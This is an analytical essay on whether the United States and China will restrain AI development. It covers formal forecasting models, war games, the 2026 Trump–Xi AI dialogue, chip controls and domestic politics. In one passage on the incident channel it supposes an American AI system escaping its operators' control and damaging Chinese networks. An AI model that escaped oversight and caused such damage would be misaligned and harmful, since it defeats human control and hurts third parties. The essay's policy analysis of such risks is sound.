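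Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, reprint one of Bueno de Mesquita's examples, a European Community negotiation over how many years to delay emission standards for medium-sized cars. Each country's weight is its influence multiplied by its level of concern.

| Countries | Preferred delay | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Netherlands, Denmark, Luxembourg | 4 years | 24.8 |
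| Greece, Belgium, Ireland | 7 years | 9.3 |
| Britain, France, Italy | 10 years | 33.6 |

The model first calculates which position would beat every other in a weighted vote. Here that position is seven years, because the countries that prefer seven years to ten have a combined weight of 34.1 against 33.6. Each country then uses expected utility to decide whether to challenge each of the others.

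Suppose that Britain values winning Germany over to its own position at 100, having to adopt Germany's position at −100, and no change at 0. Germany's level of concern is 80 out of 100, so the model gives an 80 per cent chance that it will resist a challenge and a 20 per cent chance that it will give in. If it resists, Britain's chance of winning depends on the other countries' support. Greece, Belgium and Ireland are equally far from both sides and stay neutral, so the chance is 33.6/(33.6 + 24.8), or 57.5 per cent. A challenge is therefore worth

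0.8 × (0.575 × 100 − 0.425 × 100) + 0.2 × 100 = 32

If Britain does nothing, the model assumes that Germany is equally likely to stay where it is or to move to the middle position of seven years, which is worth 50 to Britain. Doing nothing is therefore worth 25, so Britain makes the challenge. The full model also accounts for attitudes to risk and for each country's estimate of how its rival sees the contest. It repeats the calculation for every pair of countries, moves those that give way, and starts another round until the bargaining seems to be over.

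Small errors in the experts' numbers can matter a lot. If they had put Greece's concern at 60 instead of 70, the starting position would have risen from seven years to ten, while the weighted average of all the positions would have stayed at about 7.4 years.

### The 90 per cent figure

Stanley Feder, who was a political analyst at the CIA, compared the model's forecasts with events. "We found the model to be accurate 90 percent of the time," he says in a profile published by the Hoover Institution, where Bueno de Mesquita is a senior fellow. The agency had made these forecasts before the events, on questions such as who would replace Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the 1991 Soviet coup would succeed.

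The best-known forecast concerned Iran. In 1984 Bueno de Mesquita published an article predicting that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would dominate Iran's politics after Khomeini, although Khomeini had chosen a different successor. When Khomeini died in 1989, Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president.

Even so, the 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret because, as Bueno de Mesquita (2011) admits in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, most of the published assessments do not explain how they measured accuracy. Green pointed out that the analysts who supplied the model's data were also right about 90 per cent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out Feder's findings that the model hit the "bull's eye" in about 60 per cent of cases, twice as often as the analysts, and that the model was right when the two disagreed.

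This reply is sound if the model and the analysts had to give equally exact answers. But Feder also said that the analysts' written forecasts were vague even when they were right. A model that always produces a number will hit more bull's eyes than an analyst who writes a cautious paragraph, even if the analyst would have given the same number if asked.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied the accuracy of experts, raised a more basic objection. *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) quotes his remark that a 90 per cent success rate is "no great achievement for meteorologists predicting that it will not rain in Phoenix". A success rate means little unless we know how often a simple rule would have succeeded. In 2004, for example, Bueno de Mesquita correctly told the Pentagon that al-Qaeda would not attack the United States before the presidential election, but anyone who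 assumed that a rare event would not happen in those few months would have made the same prediction. Bueno de Mesquita answered that most of his questions were difficult and controversial, and that he had published hundreds of forecasts before their outcomes were known.

Tetlock also argued that beating individual experts is easy, since an average of several experts' opinions usually beats them. The model combines information from several people, so some of its advantage may come from pooling what they know.

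### Testing the model against an average

Researchers tested this possibility on 162 issues that the European Union had decided, using experts' estimates of the parties' positions and levels of concern. In *Evidence with insight*, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén report that Bueno de Mesquita's original model did much worse than an average of the positions weighted by influence and concern. The model had done about as well as its competitors in a smaller 1994 study, which they attribute to luck.

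Bueno de Mesquita then built a more complicated model and tested it on the same issues and nine others with fuller data. The table shows the average error on a 100-point scale if all the parties have equal influence.

| Method | All 162 issues | 37 issues with no existing policy to fall back on | Nine issues with fuller data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 | 29.4 | 21.5 |
| New model | 22.8 | 16.9 | 8.9 |
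| Weighted average | 22.5 | 19.4 | 11.8 |

Overall, the new model was no better than the average, but it did better on the issues where Bueno de Mesquita expected harder bargaining. This is encouraging, though nine issues are very few and the outcomes were already known when he made the comparison. Under the earlier researchers' assumption that influence depends on formal voting power where the rules allow majority decisions, the new model's error on the 162 issues rises to 25.8, against 23.7 for the average.

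On this evidence, most of the accuracy comes from the experts' numbers. Calculating threats and challenges made the original model less accurate than an average of its own inputs. The parties may still have been calculating, because Schneider and his co-authors note that the weighted average approximates a standard solution for rational bargainers who seek a deal that satisfies everyone. They think the original model did badly because EU governments expect to need one another's help later and seldom use threats. The United States and China have less reason to accommodate each other, so a model of threats might suit them better, but the EU data cannot show whether it does.

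Bueno de Mesquita's method treats each participant as calculating and policy as the result of their struggle. In his Iranian forecast, the players were rivals within one regime. This approach is closer to Allison's bargaining model than to his model of the state as a single chooser, so even a clear success for the method would not show that states are unitary actors. To apply the method to AI restraint, a forecaster would need to list the people and organisations that matter in Washington and Beijing and estimate what each wants. Outsiders would find this hard for any government, and especially for China's leadership.

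Outsiders also cannot fully check the method. Bueno de Mesquita's former firm owns the original code and has not published it. Scholz and colleagues had to reconstruct the model from scattered and sometimes inconsistent papers, though they did reproduce his published results. They could not examine how he questions experts, because he has not described this in the open literature. Forecasts that anyone can score afterwards, such as those made before the 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, avoid some of these problems.

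### War games

In a war game, teams play governments or armed forces responding to an unfolding crisis, and organisers usually decide the effects of their moves. Unlike the respondents in most survey experiments, players face opponents who react. Schelling, who also promoted these exercises, wrote in 1961 that they were held partly because no straightforward analysis could predict an outcome or map all the possible routes to it.

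American officials played many war games during the Cold War. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Reid Pauly (2018) used declassified records of these games to study why leaders might refrain from using nuclear weapons, and found that players were generally reluctant to use them. The games are better evidence about leaders than most experiments, because some of the players were responsible for such decisions in real life or advised people who were.

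A player who is reluctant to use nuclear weapons may fear retaliation, doubt that the weapons would be militarily useful, worry about the country's reputation or think it wrong to use them. All these motives are compatible with a rational-actor model, but they imply different behaviour against an opponent who cannot retaliate. Records of what the players said to one another can help to distinguish the motives, as recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings did for Iraq.

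There are also too few war games to estimate how likely a rare decision is. If players avoided nuclear weapons in all of ten games, the true chance of nuclear use in each game could still be about one in four, because at that rate ten games in a row would pass without it about 5 per cent of the time. Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them reckless or careful to look responsible in front of colleagues.

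Intelligence Rising is a similar exercise about AI, in which players act as governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years. International agreements recurred in the games, but so did challenges to their durability, and the organisers thought that races were destabilising. This account is good evidence that players who start as competitors can reach an agreement, but much weaker evidence of how often real governments would do so.

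The organisers' assumptions also affect the result. As in the formal models of the AI race, a player's decision to cooperate depends on how likely an unsafe system is to cause a disaster and how easily rivals can detect cheating. Organisers should therefore expect more cooperation and less racing if they make disasters likely and cheating easy to detect. If two groups of officials play under different rules, any difference in how often they cooperate may be due entirely to the rules.

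Experienced players do not necessarily behave differently from students. Green ran two role-plays of the nurses' dispute with people who had relevant experience, including negotiators, managers and mediators. Neither group reached an agreement in the time available, but both then correctly named the decision they thought would have followed. Of the 20 student groups that acted out the same dispute, 16 gave the right answer. Two experienced groups are far too few to show whether experience helps.

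Language models can play thousands of such games cheaply, but they are weak evidence about human leaders. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same 490 prisoner's dilemmas, set in realistic situations such as a defence minister choosing whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons. The share of cooperative choices ranged from 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. A researcher using a model as a stand-in for a head of government would therefore forecast an arms race with Grok and a treaty with Claude. The benchmark tests whether AI systems behave safely, and the results are informative about that. But companies train these systems to behave in particular ways, and unlike leaders, the models cannot lose office and have no generals to satisfy or country to defend.

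## What Washington and Beijing have done about AI restraint

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had agreed to develop AI more slowly. The closest they came to a limit was an understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions.

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

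### The September summit

Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part for the United States, which proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

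During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, he and President Trump agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They scheduled the dialogue's next exchange for November. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists these agreements seventh. None of the eight items limits the development, testing or deployment of AI.

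The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese ministry listed them as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is trivial, but it is a reason not to treat one government's summary of an agreement as proof of what the other accepted.

Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

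These details matter because a warning may hurt the sender and still not be believed. Suppose an American AI system escapes its operators' control and damages Chinese computer networks. A prompt warning might stop Beijing from mistaking the damage for an attack, but it would also reveal an embarrassing failure and perhaps a secret capability. Beijing might also doubt the warning, because the United States would have a reason to send the same one after a deliberate attack. This is Fearon's problem of private information combined with a reason to lie. The two sides could reduce it by agreeing in advance what they must report and what evidence they must provide.

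### What each side held back

American officials made clear that they had not agreed to slow down. At the summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Earlier that month he had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The United States had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

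Xi was more conciliatory. He said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", and China later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Neither statement committed China to slow its development or admit inspectors. A country that is behind also has a reason to favour rules that restrain the country ahead, so Xi's words are weak evidence of what China would accept for itself. Similarly, in 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed limits on multiple warheads that suited its own position.

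### The November meeting

Bessent described the American plans for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. He warned, "Our interests will not always coincide." The plans included no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

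Better testing could make AI safer without either country slowing down, but it could also weaken the case for restraint. If shared testing methods reduced the harm from racing in the RAND example from 3 to 1, mutual restraint would no longer be stable. Two countries already racing would each get 5 instead of 3, but two that would otherwise have held back would race and each get 5 instead of 6. The United States and China are already racing, so on these figures they would gain.

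Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a "relationship of strategic stability" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him describing the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and, elsewhere, only "major military actions". The broader version would affect far more weapons, including defences that have to react within seconds. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,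 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

Both governments probably give up little by making the narrower promise. Neither is likely to want a machine to start a war by itself, so each might keep a human involved whatever the other did. The United States was in a similar position when it gave up biological weapons under a treaty that had no inspections. The promise would be harder to keep if one side believed that waiting for human approval would lose it a battle. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance, because they could not tell whether an officer had considered an attack carefully or approved a computer's recommendation in a few seconds.

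### Did the dialogue meet in November?

On 24 November, the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on what the dialogue should cover, still described the next round as due that month. By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place or produced anything. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so officials may have discussed AI there without calling it a formal round.

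In the article, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on this would go further than anything the governments had announced, because it would put requirements on the companies building AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

A delay of a few weeks would not show that either side had lost interest. In September the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months, leaving most of the difficult questions for later meetings.

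### Chips and supply chains

The United States tightened its restrictions on China while these talks continued. On 16 November, the Commerce Department moved to limit China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that rent out computing power. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Renting lets Chinese companies use advanced chips without importing them. Bessent expected the new restrictions to curtail this remote access, as AsiaOne reported.

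The United States still let China buy one fairly advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, under licence. Bessent said China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chips. If so, an American offer to sell more H200s would do little to persuade Beijing to show restraint.

Shortly before the summit, the United States also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about it on 16 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive groups. She also said the two sides were still in contact about the leaders' meeting (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*), which went ahead.

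Chip controls could make a later pause easier or harder to agree. In Gan's model, a follower with less computing power takes longer to catch up, so limiting China's supply of chips would give the United States more time to respond if China cheated. But Roussel and colleagues found that a state that is modestly behind is more tempted to race. China may also take the controls as evidence that the United States wants to dominate it, which would be another case of the security dilemma. Bessent presented the American lead as a defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but Chinese officials have no obvious reason to see it as defensive.

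The talks and the chip rule may not belong to a single strategy. Bessent had spoken publicly of differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. After the Shenzhen meeting he played them down and said all officials were committed to following Trump's instructions. If the United States is modelled as one decision-maker, the talks were an offer and the chip rule was pressure. In a bureaucratic model, two departments may have been pursuing different policies.

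### How the forecasts fared

Analysts had expected roughly this outcome. On 14 September, the Atlantic Council published *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose title continues "Don't count them out either." On 22 September, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks might be possible.

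Both correctly predicted that the summit would not slow AI, but this was easy to predict because arms control agreements are rare and Trump had publicly played down the need to slow down. Tetlock's objection that forecasting no rain in Phoenix takes little skill applies here.

Narrower cooperation was harder to predict, but it had become easier by 22 September because the United States had proposed the alert system at talks the previous weekend. A forecast that two leaders "may" find an opening is also hard to prove wrong, since it could have been defended as a description of what was possible even if they had agreed nothing on AI.

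After the summit, analysts told ABC News that substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, though modest steps might follow (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who studied how doves and hawks win support for arms treaties, told ABC that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing. She thought this made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Events over the next ten weeks were consistent with her view, though that is a short period in which to test it.

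More specific forecasts would provide a better test. Before the Miami summit, a forecaster could give a probability that the two governments will publish a definition of an AI incident by the end of March 2027, or that they will exchange test results for a named AI model. An analyst who made such forecasts with a formal model could then compare the model's record with that of people who used only their own judgement.

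### Three explanations for talks without limits

The record so far is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma. If Trump meant literally that whoever wins with AI wins, the United States would race even if it were certain China would hold back. It would still have reason to set up an incident channel, because a warning can prevent an accidental conflict without slowing either side. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles.

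The two governments could also be in a stag hunt, each afraid of a catastrophe but unsure whether the other would hold back. Talks about testing and incidents would then be a cautious first step, and chip controls would be insurance in case the other side kept racing. Xi's remarks about human control and Bessent's about shared risks fit this account, but both men would also have had reason to make them in a prisoner's dilemma.

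Finally, the two leaders may have wanted a success to show at home. Trump used Xi's visit to show off a redecorated Washington, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), and Bessent counted the military understanding among the main achievements of the Asian trip. An agreement to talk gives a leader something to announce without requiring any company or ministry to give anything up. This explanation differs from the other two in the leader's main aim, but it is compatible with either, because a leader who wants applause may also have views about whether to race.

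Suppose an analyst starts by treating the three explanations as equally likely. Suppose also that talks that produced no limits had an 80 per cent chance of occurring in a prisoner's dilemma, 70 per cent in a stag hunt without trust, and 90 per cent if leaders mainly wanted a success to show. After seeing such talks, the analyst should put the probabilities of the three explanations at 33, 29 and 38 per cent. These are close to the one-third that each started with, so the talks provide almost no evidence about which explanation is right.

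The chip rule also does little to show which explanation is right, because a government might adopt such a rule to keep its lead in a prisoner's dilemma, to protect itself against an untrusted rival in a stag hunt, or to look tough on China before a friendly summit.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

The three explanations predict different behaviour in situations that the two governments have not yet faced.

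| Situation | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt without trust | Success to show at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government learns that its rival has slowed down | It keeps racing | It slows down too | It does whatever is popular |
| The rival proposes inspections | It accepts only if cheating would bring a large enough penalty | It accepts if inspectors would not learn too many secrets | It prefers a promise that needs no inspectors |
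| A step towards restraint has a visible cost | It takes the step only in return for enforceable limits | It may take a small step to test the rival | It avoids the step |
| The summit ends | Officials keep working on accidents | Officials start to discuss limits | Work stops until the next summit |

The first row is the most direct test, but restraint can be hard to recognise. In September, Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown and OpenAI cut back its development. If Chinese developers then released models less often, they might be responding in kind, as in a stag hunt, or they might be short of chips. The November rule makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. Internal Chinese documents or conversations might settle the question, as Saddam Hussein's recordings helped to do for Iraq, but outsiders are unlikely to see them soon.

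Accepting inspections would be more informative than refusing them, because a government that wants a deal may still refuse in order to protect military secrets. Suppose both governments let inspectors into their largest data centres without agreeing on any penalty for cheating. If the chance of this was 2 per cent in a prisoner's dilemma, 20 per cent in a stag hunt and 4 per cent if leaders wanted only to claim a success, the analyst's probability for the stag hunt would rise from 29 to 73 per cent. These percentages are invented, but any step that is much more likely under one explanation than under the others would similarly raise the probability of that explanation.

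A visible sacrifice is good evidence of a government's intentions only if a government that planned to exploit its rival would be less willing to make it. If the United States suspended part of its chip rule in return for Chinese safety measures, it would give up some of the advantage that a government seeking domination would most want to keep. But it might also relax the rule to help American companies sell more chips, which would show little about its intentions towards China, so an analyst would have to know why it had acted.

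The incident channel could provide a smaller test. If a government used it to report a serious failure in one of its own laboratories that the other side had not detected, it would accept embarrassment, and perhaps expose a weakness, to reduce a shared danger. The report would be better evidence of cooperation than the agreement to set up the channel, though it would not show whether that government was willing to slow down.

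## Domestic politics and beliefs behind the AI race

In September 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The heads of several leading American AI companies agreed, but President Trump did not. Modelling the United States as one player requires assigning it one of these views. China is even harder to model because outsiders disagree about whether its leaders want to reach superintelligence first or to spread AI widely through the economy.

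### What American voters want

In late September the AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 2,140 American adults. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, while only 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

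These answers are about payoffs. In the RAND model, a country has more reason to hold back if it cares less about being first and more about the shared downsides of racing. Most voters seem closer to that position than the president is.

But someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may not accept every consequence of slowing it. The 64 per cent figure doesn't show how many people would still want a slowdown if it let China catch up, or how many would change their vote over the issue. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, found in its own poll that voters want the next president to back a slowdown, but this doesn't show how strongly they want it.

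Suppose 64 of every 100 voters in a district want slower development and 8 want it faster. Only 3 of the 64 would switch to a candidate for promising a slowdown, and the candidate would lose 4 votes to hostile advertising. The candidate does better by staying silent, although voters favour a slowdown by eight to one. If fear for their jobs led 6 voters to switch instead of 3, the candidate would do better by making the promise.

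Neither party has yet won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. Two thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. A rival could therefore gain by taking up the issue, but would first have to convince people who trust neither party.

### Company money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the November congressional elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The largest network, Leading the Future, favors light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario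 Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats, including more than $21 million on one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest November races also lost.

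The money may still have had an effect. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Money spent in a safe seat is unlikely to change who wins, but the winner may remember it. Some politicians may also have kept quiet about AI to avoid being treated as Bores was, and election results cannot show how many did.

On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Many opponents of data centres worry about farmland, water and electricity bills, so these results are weak evidence that voters support restraint towards China. The results could still slow AI development by making it harder for developers to find sites for their computers.

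### Bills before Congress

Congress has been slow to act on AI. House committees passed eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

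By early December, members had proposed three stronger bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stricter state laws in force. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would test advanced models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
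| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the restraint that game theorists model, and it was the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumed, developers would have eight times as much by then.

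Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a vote. Trump could still veto a bill, and Congress would need two thirds of both chambers to override him. The president can therefore block a policy that most voters and most legislators want, so his preferences matter more to a forecast than the average American's.

A law that limited the pace of AI development would also affect the game with China. Chinese officials could read it, and a president could not reverse it as easily as a promise made in a speech. If the game is a stag hunt, the law would give China more reason to expect American restraint and so to hold back, but if it is a prisoner's dilemma, the law would give China an opportunity to overtake the United States. Legislators who had already accepted limits on American companies would probably accept the same limits in a treaty more readily, which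 would enlarge the president's win-set.

### What the White House believes

Trump told reporters on 13 September that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to stay ahead. He said "we can put guardrails", but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". Superville and Tang (2026) also report, in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, that he thought winning would help address the risks.

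Trump said he did not expect the feared outcomes at all. In the usual picture of a tragic race, each side knows the technology is unsafe but fears losing the race more. A Lowy Institute essay assumes this of the American and Chinese governments when it applies Tan's "suicide region" to them. In the RAND example, a president who expects no catastrophe puts the shared cost, c, near zero and races, even if he would have held back had he shared the beliefs of many AI researchers.

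New evidence of danger will not change Trump's decision if he is in Tan's situation, but it might if he simply thinks the danger is small. There is some support for the second possibility. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) reports that officials who had dismissed AI's security risks for months changed both their statements and their actions after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented cyberattack abilities, in April 2026. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing the MONITOR Act's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration was already doing.

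Trump may also have been bargaining. He made his remarks less than two weeks before Xi's visit, and a leader who announces before talks that he is ready to slow down gives away a concession. Outsiders cannot infer from a president's public position how far he would go in private. Kennedy, for example, privately agreed to remove US missiles from Turkey.

The administration has preferred agreements with companies to laws. On 29 September the White House announced an agreement with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The same day Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

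The accord is not binding. In early December its members set deadlines for four of its main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

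Auditors could help each company see what the others are doing, which cooperation in a stag hunt requires. But the companies choose the auditors, and no law punishes a company that ignores them. Two weeks before the accord, advocacy groups including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund made a similar objection in a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), which also signed it. They wrote that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked the government to set mandatory standards.

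Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought that neither major safety legislation nor global cooperation was likely before a serious incident. Congress has not passed any of the December bills, so they do not yet contradict this prediction.

### Companies as players

On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of A.I. models", as quoted in Isaac's *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026). He said Anthropic would give outside evaluators access to its internal work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day his company would do the same. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the pace should be slower.

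If these leaders meant what they wrote, the companies are in a stag hunt. But a company that intended to race regardless could also gain by urging others to slow down. A general slowdown would also benefit the companies already ahead. Trump's allies have dismissed the calls to slow down as overblown or self-serving.

Restraint among several companies needs more trust than restraint between two. Suppose each of the six companies in the accord will hold back only if it thinks the chance that all five others will do so is above one half. If it gives each rival an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five will is 59 per cent, which is enough. If it gives each an 80 per cent chance, the figure falls to 33 per cent, and the company races even though it thinks each rival will probably hold back. A joint public commitment can help because the companies' decisions are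 then no longer independent.

American competition law also restricts what rival companies may agree to. Amodei therefore asked the government for a waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). A model of the companies alone would leave out the government's role in deciding whether they can cooperate.

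Companies' actions are better evidence of their priorities than their statements are. For example, a company that cared only about speed would not unilaterally cancel the release of a new model because it had failed safety tests.

But a model that failed such tests might also drive away customers or bring lawsuits, so the company could have commercial reasons to hold it back. The decision would be good evidence that the company would accept a short delay for the sake of safety, its reputation or both, but it would be little help in predicting whether the company would stay six months behind a competitor that refused to slow down.

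A company is not always a single actor either. At OpenAI, Altman called for a slower pace while Brockman was among the biggest donors to the network that opposes strict regulation. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. OpenAI's chief scientist said that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development.

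Employees can also discourage racing by resigning. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry a few days before Amodei's essay and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Experienced researchers are hard to replace, so if enough of them would resign rather than work on an unsafe project, racing becomes slower and less attractive to the company's managers, even if the managers see little danger.

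### What China's leaders and companies want

China's published plans are consistent with more than one account of its aims. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Under the plan, adoption of new AI devices and agents is to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan does not set a date for building superintelligence.

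In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications, and that China should become self-reliant in chips and basic software. He also said that AI brought unprecedented risks. Two years earlier the Politburo had called for attention to *tongyong* AI, a term that can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. The leadership's goal appears much more ambitious if the term is translated as artificial general intelligence.

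China's Cyberspace Administration reviews public chatbots, largely to control what they say about politics, so it will tend to see AI as a threat to order. The planning and industry ministries promote adoption and domestic chip production, and will tend to see AI as a source of growth. Outsiders know little about how these bodies argue with one another, or whether any of them has proposed limits on the most capable systems.

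Some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, has said in interviews that the company's goal is artificial general intelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that artificial general intelligence would be only a beginning and that the final aim was artificial superintelligence. Wu was speaking at a conference for Alibaba's cloud-computing customers, so he had a reason to sound ambitious, but American executives make similar statements to their investors.

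The public evidence therefore suggests that the Chinese government mainly wants wide use of AI, self-reliance and political control, and that some companies want more. It is weak evidence about secret work, since a military programme to build superintelligence would not appear in an economic plan. Wide use is also compatible with racing, because both need advanced chips and capable models. Chinese leaders could change their goals if superintelligence seemed close or if they thought the United States was about to build it.

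Analysts could repeat the mistake behind the missile gap if they assume that Beijing must want superintelligence because Washington does. But if they read only China's economic plans, they could miss a secret programme, as Western governments missed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

China's aims could change an American decision. In the RAND example with c = 3, the United States should hold back if it thinks the chance that China will hold back is above 53 per cent. Evidence that China was mainly pursuing wide use of AI might raise that estimate from 20 to 70 per cent, making restraint the better choice. With c = 1, the same evidence would make no difference, so a president who sees no serious danger in AI has little reason to care whether China is racing towards superintelligence.

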